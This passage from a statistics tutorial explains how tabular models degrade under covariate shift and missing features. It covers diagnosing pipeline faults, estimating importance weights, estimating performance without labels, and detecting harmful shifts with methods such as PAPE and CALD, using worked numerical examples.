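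*Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) notes that a change in the pattern of missing values may cancel everything a model gains from using that pattern. This can easily happen when developers fill gaps in the training data with measurements that will not be available in deployment.

### Lost features and later dates

Sometimes a whole feature disappears because a sensor fails or a supplier stops sending data. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) removed features from the test rows of twelve datasets and replaced them with the training average or the most common category. The table shows the average relative loss of accuracy on the four binary classification datasets.

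| Model | 20% of features missing | 40% missing | 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 6.5% | 19.2% | 31.0% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 3.5% | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| TabPFN, original version | 4.8% | 11.8% | 23.5% |
| Plain neural network | 2.4% | 6.2% | 18.5% |
| NODE (neural network built from soft trees) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 10.9% |

A model that loses little accuracy when features are missing is not necessarily the best choice. NODE had less accuracy to lose because it ranked 22nd of 24 models with all features present. CatBoost ranked second with all features, first with 20% missing and fourth with 40% missing. The loss in accuracy also depended on which features were missing. It had a correlation of 0.74 with the sum of the missing features' correlations with the label.

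Filling a lost column with its average creates another concept shift, because the value that used to describe average people now appears for everyone. Cheng and colleagues got consistently better results from models trained on only the remaining features. A team can train such fallback models in advance on the source data, in case it loses columns from its most important suppliers.

Random test splits hide many of these problems because they put rows from the same months, and often from the same version of the pipeline, in both the training and test sets. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) collected eight industrial datasets, including loan defaults, insurance quotes and delivery times, with a median of 261 features. It compared four models on random and time-based splits. The models ranked differently on the two kinds of split, and XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, had a smaller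 lead on the time-based ones. The comparison does not separate changes in pipelines from changes in customers. It also predates current tabular foundation models, which newer benchmarks such as BeyondArena include.

Rubachev and colleagues also examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks and found that in eleven, the features or the split leaked information about the test labels. Two of the eleven, electricity and eye_movements, are in TabFSBench, so its accuracy figures for intact data may be too high.

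### Finding the cause

The investigation should begin with schema and range checks, which are quick and need no labels. A schema lists each column's type, its permitted values and the minimum share of rows that must have a value. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system at Google that hundreds of product teams used to check several petabytes of data a day. One team found that a text feature was lower case in serving but mixed case in training. Lower-casing it in the training pipeline measurably improved the model.

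Automatically generated checks can be too strict or too lax. Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026), in *PrismaDV*, describe an invented case in which a check rejects a batch of bookings because of the harmless country code "GER" but has no rule for the batch's real problem. Every revenue figure is the same, so the training code, which divides revenue by its standard deviation, would divide by zero. Their system uses language models to read the code that will process the data and write checks suited to that code. Across 60 tasks, it beat the alternatives by more than 26 F1 points at predicting which data errors would cause trouble.

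The next check is the rate of missing values for each data source, counting values that equal a default as missing. A small overall rise, such as from 2% to 4%, could mean that a partner who supplies 2% of applications has stopped sending incomes altogether. The loss of troponin results at Mayo Clinic was a fault of this kind.

The third step is to replay old rows. The team takes the stored raw events from which some source rows were built and runs them through the current pipeline. It then compares the new features with the saved ones. The people and the dates are the same, so any difference must come from the pipeline or the tables it looks up. The old rows also have labels, so the team can measure how much a fault lowers performance.

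Leest and colleagues extend replay to faults that occur only in live operation, such as failed joins, stale tables and delayed events. They use logs to estimate how often each fault occurs, then reproduce it at that rate in labelled source rows. In one simulated week, a join failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a payment code would have helped the most. In another simulated week, refreshing a stale activity table would have lowered the F1 score. The faults were artificial and mostly assumed to be known, so it is unclear how well the method would work in a real incident.

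Replaying stored raw events cannot detect a change that happened before the events were stored. For example, old glucose readings come from the old sensor, and old intake forms lack the new question. Detecting a new sensor's offset requires measuring the same patients with both sensors.

Population explanations come last and can also be checked with arithmetic. Suppose a lender's branch customers average 52 years of age and its app customers 31, and the app's share of applications rises from 10% to 30%. The average age should then fall from 49.9 to 45.7. If it falls to 41, the shift to the app explains only about half of the change, and the team should look at the ages within each channel. Even if the average matches exactly, app customers might still repay at a different rate from branch customers with the same recorded features.

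## Estimating importance weights

If the team finds no pipeline fault and the population has changed, it can weight the source rows to represent the target. It can use the same weights to estimate performance, refit the model and build prediction sets. Counting rows gave weights of 0.556 for group A and 5 for group B, but almost every row in a wide table is unique, so the team has to estimate w(x) with a model.

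### The trouble with dividing two densities

Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, warn that estimating the target and source densities separately and dividing the first by the second, though the obvious approach, tends to perform poorly because densities are hard to estimate, particularly with many features. A histogram with ten bins per feature has 100 cells for two features but 10 billion for ten, so with ten features nearly all of the cells are empty.

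Division also magnifies errors in the source density. Suppose a group of patients makes up 2% of the target and 0.5% of the source, so its weight is 4. If the analyst underestimates the source share by 0.25 percentage points, the weight doubles to 8. The same error for a group that makes up half of the source changes its weight by only 0.5%.

Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, prove that estimating the source and target densities separately can still work for distributions that are easy to learn, such as mixtures of normal distributions. Their method needs a bound B well above the weights of almost all target rows, and it ignores source rows whose estimated weights exceed B. The source density estimate must be about B times as accurate as the target density estimate. For example, with a bound of 20 and a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the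 source estimate can be off by only about 0.1 points. Clinical and industrial tables seldom follow such simple distributions because they contain codes, counts and missing values, so analysts usually estimate the density ratio directly.

### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching picks the weights that make the source rows resemble the target rows as closely as possible, as measured by MMD. With n source rows x_i and m target rows z_j, it minimises

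(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_k w_i w_k k(x_i, x_k) − (2/nm) Σ_i Σ_j w_i k(x_i, z_j),

while keeping every weight between 0 and a fixed maximum and the average weight close to 1. This expression is MMD² without the term that depends only on the target. With the kernel used earlier for groups A and B, the full MMD² is

(0.9 w_A − 0.5)² + (0.1 w_B − 0.5)².

With both weights at 1 it equals 0.32, as before, and it reaches zero at 0.556 and 5.

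The method produces weights only for the source rows it is given, so there is no simple way to test a kernel width on held-out rows. Like MMD, it is also slow on large samples. Although the method is popular, Adil and Błasiok point out that, under the usual assumptions, its guarantee is no better than that of a much simpler method, which fits a model to the quantity of interest and averages the predictions over the target rows.

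### KLIEP and least-squares fitting

Two other methods model the ratio as a function, w(x) = Σ α_l φ_l(x), where the φ_l are usually Gaussian kernels centred on some of the rows. An analyst can evaluate this function on any row, including new ones.

KLIEP, the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure of Sugiyama and colleagues, maximises the average of log w(z_j) over the target rows. The average of w(x_i) over the source rows must equal 1, which stops all the weights from growing together. In the running example, KLIEP maximises 0.5 log w_A + 0.5 log w_B subject to 0.9 w_A + 0.1 w_B = 1. The solution is again w_A = 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556 and w_B = 0.5/0.1 = 5. The analyst chooses the kernel width by fitting the weight function to some of the target rows at each candidate width and comparing the average log weight on the rest.

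Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting, or uLSIF, minimises the squared error between the fitted ratio ŵ and the true ratio w. The true ratio is unknown, but it drops out when the square is expanded:

½ E_S[(ŵ − w)²] = ½ E_S[ŵ²] − E_T[ŵ] + constant.

The middle term comes from the identity E_S[ŵ w] = E_T[ŵ]. Both remaining averages need only features. *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift* (2017) gives the steps. Let H be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the source rows and h the average of φ(x) over the target rows. With a ridge penalty λ, the coefficients are

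α = (H + λI)⁻¹ h,

and the analyst sets any negative weights to zero. Because the solution has a closed form, so does the leave-one-out error, as *Condition Number Analysis of Kernel-based Density Ratio Estimation* (2009) explains. The analyst can therefore try many penalties and kernel widths quickly.

The penalty shrinks large weights most. With one function per group, H has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal, and both entries of h are 0.5. With no penalty, the weights are 0.556 for group A and 5 for group B. A penalty of 0.1 reduces group A's weight by 10%, to 0.5, and halves group B's to 2.5.

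### The domain classifier

The domain classifier from the detection step can also supply weights. Let π(x) be its probability that a row with features x comes from the target. By Bayes' rule,

w(x) = (n_source / n_target) × π(x) / (1 − π(x)).

The factor in front corrects for the sizes of the two samples. The table shows the formula applied to 1,000 source patients and 200 target patients.

| Group | Source rows | Target rows | π | Odds | Weight |
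|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.556 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 1 | 5 |

The weights add up to 900 × 0.556 + 100 × 5 = 1,000, and their squares add up to 900 × 0.309 + 100 × 25 = 2,778. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 2,778 = 360. If the analyst's software gives both classes equal total weight during training, the analyst must omit the size factor because the odds already include it.

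Logistic regression assumes that log w(x) is linear in its input features. That holds for two normal distributions with the same variance, but if the variances differ, the model also needs squared terms. Adil and Błasiok prove that logistic regression works when the source and target belong to the same exponential family, such as the normal, gamma or binomial distributions, and the model uses the right transformed features. They also cover a kernel version, which requires only that the log ratio be smooth enough. Both guarantees limit how far apart the distributions may be. Their general bound is too loose for planning a sample size, because halving the permitted error multiplies the number of rows it requires by 256.

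### Choosing a method for a mixed table

The kernel methods compare rows by distance, which is awkward when a table mixes numbers and categories. If an analyst standardises the numeric features and gives each hospital ward its own 0/1 column, being on different wards adds 2 to the squared distance between two patients, as much as an age difference of 1.4 standard deviations. If the analyst also standardises the ward columns, a ward with 1% of the patients adds about 100 to the squared distance between its patients and those on other wards, which can outweigh every other feature.

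A tree-based domain classifier is usually the best starting point for a wide table with both categorical and numeric features, because boosted trees can split on either type and can handle missing values. It isn't always the most accurate method. In one example in *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019), weights from a random forest classifier had a root-mean-square error of 0.355, compared with 0.139 for uLSIF. For a few smooth numeric features, uLSIF is fast and easy to tune. KLIEP suits the same tables and keeps the weights positive, but it has no closed-form solution. Kernel mean matching makes most sense when the source sample is small and the analyst needs weights only for those rows.

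### What each extra feature costs

Even perfect weights can leave too little data. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, work out the loss for independent normal features with variance 1. If one feature's mean rises by 0.3, its weight is w(x) = exp(0.3x − 0.045). Since the weights average 1, the effective fraction of the source sample is 1 / E_S[w²] = exp(−0.09), or 91%. Independent features multiply, so d of them leave a fraction

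exp(−0.09d).

The table also shows the AUROC of the best possible domain classifier, which for this example is Φ(0.3√(d/2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Shifted features | Effective fraction | Effective rows out of 1,000 | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 914 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 41% | 407 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 11 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.0000015% | far below 1 | 0.999 |

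A shift of 0.3 standard deviations is hard to see in a histogram, yet fifty such shifts together reduce the effective sample size to almost nothing. The formula for effective sample size never gives less than 1 when applied to actual weights, so an analyst's estimate for the last row would be far too high.

Correlation between features can greatly raise or lower the effective fraction. If each pair of the fifty features has a correlation of 0.5 and all the means rise together, the fraction is 84% instead of 1.1%. But two features with a correlation of 0.9 that shift by 0.3 in opposite directions leave only 17%, compared with 84% if they were independent, because the target contains combinations of values that are rare in the source. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding a feature never increases the effective fraction in the population. They also trained decision trees on a million simulated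 rows with the true weights, and the error grew as they added more shifted features, even though the label depended on only one feature.

### When the classifier is too good

A domain classifier with an AUROC near 1 separates almost all target rows from source rows. Few source rows then resemble the target, and those few receive nearly all the weight. If the separation is perfect, the source and target don't overlap, and no estimation method can create the missing overlap. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) mentions telescoping, which splits a large shift into smaller steps and multiplies the ratios. Telescoping can make the estimated weights more accurate, but it doesn't add source rows that resemble the target.

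Before giving up on importance weighting, the team should find out which features separate the training and deployment samples. If a new serial number separates them but affects neither the label nor the prediction, the team can drop it, which may restore overlap.

AUROC can be low even when the source does not cover the whole target population. Suppose 5% of the target patients are children, the source contains only adults, and the adults have the same distribution in both. The best possible AUROC is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. The team should therefore also look at the target rows with the highest π, where the children would appear.

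### Checking the weights

The average weight over the source should be close to 1, and the weighted source should match the target on every feature. The usual check is the standardised difference between the weighted source mean and the target mean for each feature. In the example with children, the weighted source would still contain no children, although they make up 5% of the target.

Weights can balance each feature separately and still be wrong. In the earlier example where diabetes and kidney disease began to occur together more often, logistic regression without an interaction term gives every patient a weight of 1. This balances each condition, but the correct weights are 1.5 for patients with neither condition, 0.2 for those with one and 3 for those with both. A better check is to train a second, more flexible classifier to separate the weighted source from the target. Its AUROC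 on held-out rows would be close to 0.5 if the weights were correct, but here it would be about 0.73.

The classifier's probabilities must also be calibrated, because a small error in π changes the odds a lot when π is close to 1. Increasing π from 0.50 to 0.52 raises the odds from 1 to 1.08, but increasing it from 0.95 to 0.97 raises them from 19 to 32. If the two samples are the same size, π for group B should be 0.833. An overconfident classifier that gives 0.95 would raise group B's weight from 5 to 19. Even after dividing by the sum of the weights, the estimated error rate in the running example would be 25.8% instead of 20%. The mistake would be detectable because the weights would average 2.4, when they should average about 1.

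AUROC does not detect miscalibrated probabilities, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks the rows. Adil and Błasiok show that if a classifier's log loss is close to the best possible, the source and target distributions it implies are close to the true ones. Analysts should therefore choose between classifiers by their log loss on held-out rows.

A flexible classifier can memorise that a particular row came from the source and give it a near-zero probability of belonging to the target, and so a near-zero weight. Cross-fitting prevents this. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) divides the data into folds and weights the source rows in each fold using a classifier trained only on the other folds. The size factor uses the row counts from that classifier's training data.

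### Clipping and its bias

*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) recommends cross-fitting too, along with mild clipping when the estimated weights are unstable. Clipping replaces every weight above a cap with the cap, which makes estimates more precise but pulls them towards the source distribution.

In the running example, capping the weights at 3 reduces group B's weight from 5 to 3. Dividing by the sum of the weights then gives group B 37.5% of the total weight instead of 50%, so the estimated error rate is 0.625 × 10% + 0.375 × 30% = 17.5%, compared with a true rate of 20%. The effective sample size rises from 360 to 543.

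Whether that is a good trade depends on the amount of data. The table compares the typical error of the two estimates, including error from both chance and bias. It treats the group sizes as fixed.

| Source rows | Typical error without clipping | Typical error with a cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 7.4 points | 6.3 points |

Clipping helps with 100 rows and hurts with 1,000, because chance errors shrink as the sample grows but the 2.5-point bias from clipping remains. The cap should therefore rise with the sample size, and the analyst should report results for several caps. A higher effective sample size alone does not justify clipping, since setting every weight to 1 would maximize it.

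The method of Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, has such a rising cap. They first estimate the relative ratio

φ(x) = w(x) / (α w(x) + 1 − α),

which compares the target with a mixture of target and source and can never exceed 1/α. With α = 0.5, the weights of 0.556 and 5 become 0.71 and 1.67. They then clip the estimate of φ and convert it back into w. Their proof gives near-optimal error rates for a regression model fitted with these weights, even if the true weights have no upper limit. It requires a smooth relative ratio, enough unlabelled rows, and finite averages of the weights raised to a power slightly above 2. The last condition excludes normal sources that are too narrow, as in Lemberger and Panico's example.

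### Dropping features that do not matter

If only ten of the fifty shifted features in the earlier example affect the label, weighting on those ten raises the effective fraction from 1.1% to 41%. Dropping the other forty is valid if they add no information about the label once the ten are known. When using the weights to evaluate an existing model, the analyst must also keep every feature the model uses, because a shift in any one of them can change the predictions even if that feature does not affect the label.

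Dropping a relevant feature can turn covariate shift into concept shift, as happened at the clinic that had no column for visit type. Maia Polo and Vicente warn that principal components analysis carries this risk because it compresses the features without regard to the label. They instead selected features based on how much information each set carried about the label. They tested this on ten datasets with artificial shifts, and most of the datasets had added noise columns. Weighting on the selected features consistently gave the lowest error, often much lower than using the true weights on all features. But they did not test an unweighted model on the selected features, so some of the gain may come from selection alone. They also kept only the shifts that left the most room for improvement.

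*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) replaces feature selection with a learned representation, a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from each row. The method first trains the network on labelled source rows to keep the information that predicts the label. It then fits a domain classifier to the representation, and finally trains a weighted predictor on the same representation. Each of these three steps uses separate data.

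Weighting on the representation gives each row the average of the original weights over all source rows with the same representation, which removes variation unrelated to the label. In one model of the shift, each feature is uniform between 0 and 1 in the source and has density 1 + τ(2x − 1) in the target. Under ordinary weighting, every irrelevant feature then multiplies the leading term of the excess error by 1 + τ²/3, so ten such features with τ = 0.5 more than double it. Weighting on the representation avoids this increase.

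The estimated weights improve more slowly with additional data when there are more dimensions. In one set of error bounds, the part due to the weights shrinks roughly as m^(−β/(2β + d)), where m is the number of rows used to estimate them, β measures the smoothness of the log ratio and d is the number of dimensions. With β = 2, halving this part of the bound takes about 23 times as many rows in 5 dimensions and 134 million times as many in 50.

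These results depend on strong assumptions. The main theorem requires the learned representation to lose no information about the label, and the true weights to have fixed upper and lower limits. Even two normal distributions with different means violate the second condition. Jiao and colleagues also give a bound for imperfect representations, with extra terms for the lost information and for any concept shift that the representation creates.

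Their experiments include three small tables with artificially biased samples. The figures are percentages of correct predictions on the target, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Blood | Breast cancer | Haberman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation, weights estimated on it | 74.4 | 92.2 | 70.0 |
| Representation, weights from original features | 66.0 | 90.6 | 66.7 |
| Representation, no weights | 63.0 | 90.6 | 66.7 |
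| Original features, weighted | 50.6 | 89.1 | 50.0 |

Weighting on the representation performed best each time, but its advantage on breast cancer was only 1.6 points, or one row in 64, and the results lack standard deviations. In the full Haberman data, 225 of 306 patients have the same label, so always predicting that label would be 74% accurate, although the biased sampling may have changed this share. The comparison also lacks an unweighted model on the original features, such as boosted trees. The experiments raised the weights to a power of at most 1 to make them less extreme, which adds a bias that the theorems do not cover.

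## Estimating the damage before labels arrive

A hospital that predicts readmission within 90 days waits three months for its first labels, and a lender may wait a year or more to learn who defaults. Until then, the team has labelled source rows, unlabelled target rows and the model's predictions for both. The team can use these to estimate the model's new error rate, or to test whether the model has probably become less accurate.

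### Weighting the validation losses

The identity R_T(f) = E_S[ w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) ] leads directly to an estimate. The analyst records the loss ℓ_i on each labelled validation row, estimates the row's importance weight w_i and computes

Σ w_i ℓ_i / Σ w_i.

The validation rows should be rows the developers kept out of training, because a model's losses on its training rows underestimate its losses on new rows.

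In the running example, suppose the validation data contain 900 patients from group A, with 90 errors, and 100 from group B, with 30 errors. The weighted errors add up to 90 × 0.556 + 30 × 5 = 200 and the weights add up to 1,000, so the estimated target error is 20%.

The effective sample size of 360 implies a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 360) = 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the unweighted error of 12%. The 2.1 is slightly too low because this formula assumes that every row's loss is equally variable. Errors vary more in group B, whose rows have the largest weights, and calculating the variance separately for each group gives 2.3 points. Neither figure includes errors in the weights themselves, which the analyst can account for by resampling patients and re-estimating the weights in each round.

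Suppose the team considers an error rate above 17% harmful. With a standard error of 2.3 points, the 95% interval runs from 15.4% to 24.6%, so the team can't yet be confident that the shift is harmful. To bring the lower end up to 17%, the team would need about 2,350 validation patients in the same mix.

When a table has many features, the weights are usually the least reliable part of the estimate. Leest and colleagues mention a variant that estimates the weights from a few slices of the data, such as "over 80" or "emergency admission", instead of from all the features. This variant is more precise, but it works only if the slices capture the changes that affect the model's loss.

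### Reading the error off the predicted probabilities

If a model's probabilities are right, we can also use them to calculate its expected error rate, without any source rows. Suppose the model predicts a 10% risk of readmission for patients in group A and 30% for those in group B. Both are below 50%, so it classifies everyone as "not readmitted", and it should be wrong for 10% of group A and 30% of group B. If the target is half A and half B, the expected error is again 20%.

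The same approach works for other metrics. Suppose the earlier model assigns a risk of 40% to 600 of 1,000 target patients and 5% to the other 400. Doctors act on the 600 high-risk patients, of whom 240 should have the outcome, and 20 of the other 400 should have it. The expected positive predictive value is 240 / 600 = 40%, and the expected sensitivity is 240 / 260 = 92%.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) derived confidence intervals for accuracy estimates of this kind in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*. In their tests on synthetic data with covariate shift, averaging the model's confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases, but the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the case.

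Error estimates based on average confidence can be wrong because a model calibrated on the source may not be calibrated on the target. Suppose the model gives every patient a 12% risk, although the true risks are 10% in group A and 30% in group B. The prediction is correct on average in the source, where 90% of patients are in group A. If only half of the target patients are in group A, the average confidence still implies an error of 12%, but the true error is 20%.

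Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, address this with a method called PAPE (probabilistic adaptive performance estimation), which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. PAPE first trains a domain classifier and turns its output into importance weights. It then uses the labelled source rows to fit a recalibration function c, which predicts the label from the model's score s, and gives each row its weight. In the example, the weighted readmission rate among patients with a score of 12% is 0.9 × 0.556 × 10% + 0.1 × 5 × 30% = 20%, so c(12%) = 20%. Finally, PAPE applies c to the scores of the target rows and averages

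c(s) m(ŷ, 1) + (1 − c(s)) m(ŷ, 0),

where ŷ is the model's prediction and m(ŷ, y) is the value of the metric for one row. For the error rate, m is 1 if ŷ and y differ and 0 otherwise, which gives 20%. The deployed model keeps its original scores and predictions, since PAPE uses the recalibrated ones only for the estimate.

Białek and colleagues prove that the estimate of a metric averaged over rows, such as accuracy, is off by at most the calibration error remaining in the target. If the recalibrated probabilities are wrong by 3 points on average, the accuracy estimate is wrong by at most 3 points. The proof does not cover metrics such as F1.

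### How accurate the estimates were

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data, with five prediction tasks in each of the 50 states. They trained five types of model on data from 2015, fitted the estimators to labelled data from 2016, and estimated performance on chunks of 2,000 rows from 2017 and 2018. They removed small datasets and any models that did worse than chance, which left 959 dataset-model pairs and 36,557 chunks.

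The table shows each method's average absolute error, measured in standard errors of the metric in a sample of 2,000 rows. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points.

| Method | How it works | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Assumes performance is the same as in 2016 | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Reverse testing | Trains a model on the target predictions and tests it on source labels | 2.31 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
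| Optimal transport | Measures the cost of matching target scores to source labels | 2.10 | – | – |
| Thresholded confidence | Counts target rows above a confidence threshold learned on the source | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidence | Assumes performance changes in proportion to mean confidence | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Calibrated confidence | PAPE without the importance weights | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
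| Importance weighting | Weights the source results | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | Recalibrates to the target, then averages | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Even an estimator that knew the exact expected accuracy would score about 0.8, because the observed accuracy of 2,000 rows varies by chance. PAPE and importance weighting are both close to this limit. At 80% accuracy, both are off by about 0.9 points on average, compared with 1.4 points for assuming no change. PAPE's advantage was largest when performance had changed a lot. When performance had changed by less than two standard errors, assuming no change was accurate enough.

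These census tables are an easy case for methods that depend on importance weights. The income task has only ten features, and Białek and colleagues say that PAPE works best with few features. They also tested it on eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tables with larger shifts, some of which may also involve concept shift. PAPE again had the lowest average error for accuracy, at 1.52, but importance weighting was close behind at 1.59. Assuming no change gave an error of 2.11. This test was still easier than a real deployment, because they fitted the estimators partly to labelled rows from the shifted populations.

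One argument for PAPE is that it should usually be more precise than importance weighting because it averages probabilities instead of 0-or-1 labels. But the calculation behind this argument treats the recalibration function as exact, when in practice it also comes from weighted labels. In the example where every patient has a score of 12%, PAPE's estimate is exactly the weighted source error, with the same standard error of 2.3 points. PAPE can gain precision only if the scores help predict which rows the model gets wrong.

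A team that finds a drop in performance will want to know which features are responsible. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) estimates the target labels by matching target rows to labelled source rows, then uses Shapley values to divide the estimated change among the features.

### Training a model to disagree

Disagreement tests train a second model to fit the labelled source rows but make different predictions from the deployed model on the target rows. They check how easily the second model can do both, and do not estimate an error rate.

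Suppose the source patients are between 40 and 70 years old. If the target patients are in the same age range, a second model that reverses the deployed model's predictions for 55-year-olds will be wrong about many 55-year-old source patients. If the target patients are all over 85, a decision tree with an added split at 80 can reverse every prediction above that age without changing any prediction for a source patient. The source data then provide little evidence about whether the deployed model is right for the target patients.

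Detectron, from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), trains a small ensemble in this way and measures how often it disagrees with the deployed model on the target rows. An unusually high rate triggers an alarm. Detectron works with boosted trees as well as neural networks, and its advantage over other tests was largest with very small samples, down to ten target rows. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) uses Detectron, citing its strong results with fewer than 100 rows and how little tuning it needs.

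D3M, from *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), is a Bayesian version designed to ignore shifts that do not lower performance. It needs no training data once the model is deployed, which helps when a hospital cannot share its records. But its detection rate varies more between runs, so its settings need more careful tuning.

### CALD

Both methods assume that the model was trained for one task and that the analyst can alter or retrain its weights. A tabular foundation model uses the same weights for every task, and training a second copy takes too much compute to be practical. Nguyen and colleagues therefore developed CALD (calibrated anchor-loss disagreement), which adjusts only the decoder, the small final network that turns the model's internal representation of a row into class probabilities.

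In their experiments, the model has 1,024 labelled source rows as context. Another 128 labelled source rows form the anchor, and the batch under test has 128 unlabelled rows. CALD first stores the model's own prediction ŷ for every row in the batch. It then runs 50 steps of gradient descent on the decoder to reduce the sum of two losses. The anchor loss is

−(1/n) Σ log q(y_i | x_i),

where q is the model's predicted probability and the sum runs over the n anchor rows. It is low when the model gives high probabilities to the true labels. The disagreement loss is low when the model gives low probabilities to its stored predictions. With two classes, it is the average of −log(1 − q(ŷ|x)) over the batch. A stored prediction with a probability of 90% contributes 2.3 to this average, and one that has fallen to 50% contributes 0.69.

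After the last step, CALD records the anchor loss, and a low value is the warning sign. When the batch resembles the source, the two losses conflict and the anchor loss stays high, because any change to the decoder that reverses predictions on the batch also worsens predictions for similar anchor rows. When the batch is very different from the source, the decoder can reverse its predictions on the batch and still fit the anchor rows.

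To set the alarm threshold, the analyst first runs the procedure on 50 batches of held-out source rows, resetting the decoder each time. CALD raises an alarm if the target batch's anchor loss is below the third-lowest of the 50 anchor losses from those runs. If nothing has changed, the 51 values are in random order, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 3/51, or 5.9%. The test is one-sided, so an unusually high anchor loss does not trigger an alarm.

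The false-alarm limit holds only if the batches are independent and the settings are fixed in advance. In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate for each dataset using known shifted data, so the limit does not apply to those results. They report that a single fixed learning rate detected shifts about as well on average as the tuned rates and kept false alarms close to the limit.

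They also prove that the anchor loss should fall under a severe shift. In simplified form,

E[λ_S] − E[λ_T] ≥ Tη(γ − εB) − O(T²η²),

where λ_S and λ_T are the final anchor losses for source and target batches, T is the number of steps and η the learning rate. The strength of the conflict on source batches is γ, while ε measures how similar the target rows are to the anchor rows in the model's internal representation, and B is a constant. The result guarantees a difference only if ε is below γ/B. Nguyen and colleagues estimated these quantities on ten benchmarks, and none met the condition. They then measured the conflict between the two losses directly and found that it was weaker on the shifted batches in nine of the ten, so the explanation may hold where the theorem doesn't apply.

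### What CALD detected

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with TabPFN 2.5 and TabICL 2 on 14 datasets and compared it with 15 other monitors, including MMD, a domain classifier, and several measures of the model's confidence or of a row's distance from the source. They did not compare it with Detectron or D3M.

The next table shows the share of batches that triggered an alarm for the seven real tabular datasets, leaving out the seven datasets of encoded images or text. Relative Mahalanobis distance compares a row's distance from each class of source rows with its distance from the source data as a whole, using the model's internal representation.

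| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | MMD | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover type | −83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Heart disease | −15.6 | 71% | 71% | 100% | 47% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Census income by state | −3.1 | 2% | 58% | 100% | 28% |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% | 100% | 8% |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 41% |
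| Adult income | +9.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 31% |

MMD detected both harmful shifts, on forest cover type and heart disease, but also raised false alarms on every batch from the five harmless shifts. CALD raised false alarms on 58% of these harmless batches with TabPFN and 56% with TabICL.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD offers the best balance between detecting harmful shifts and ignoring benign ones. Their results support this better for encoded images and text than for tables. With TabICL, CALD detected at least 99% of batches in each of the five harmful image and text shifts, although with TabPFN it detected only 19% of batches of tissue images from a new hospital. On the five harmless shifts in real tables, relative Mahalanobis distance had a lower average false alarm rate (41%) than CALD. It missed more of the heart disease batches than CALD did, but two tables with harmful shifts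 are too few to settle which method is better for a clinical or industrial table.

The false alarms occur because the anchor loss can respond to a change anywhere in the data, while accuracy changes only if the shift changes the share of rows the model gets wrong. In the diabetes data, the shift was from emergency to planned admissions. With TabPFN, the anchor loss ended near 0.75 for emergency batches and 0.4 for planned ones, although the model was slightly more accurate on the planned admissions.

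As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues propose also requiring a set drop in the model's average confidence before raising an alarm. This extra condition can only remove alarms. But it brings back the need for calibrated probabilities, and if the model makes wrong predictions with high confidence for a new group of patients, the condition would suppress the alarm.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 1 out of 6 for a paper on TabPFN written by an AI agent. The reviewers were the researchers whose unpublished question the agent had been given. Two of the CALD researchers co-wrote the study, and it could easily be mistaken for a critical review of CALD, but the score is for the agent's paper and is not evidence about CALD.

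### A number or an alarm

| Approach | Main assumptions | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted losses | Fixed p(y\|x), overlap, accurate weights | Error rate with an interval | A few rows dominate the estimate |
| Average confidence | Probabilities calibrated on the target | Error rate with an interval | Misses errors the model makes with confidence |
| PAPE | Fixed p(y\|x), overlap, accurate weights | Error rate with an interval | Poor weights produce the wrong recalibration |
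| Disagreement tests | Comparable batches when nothing has changed | Alarm | Alarms for harmless shifts |

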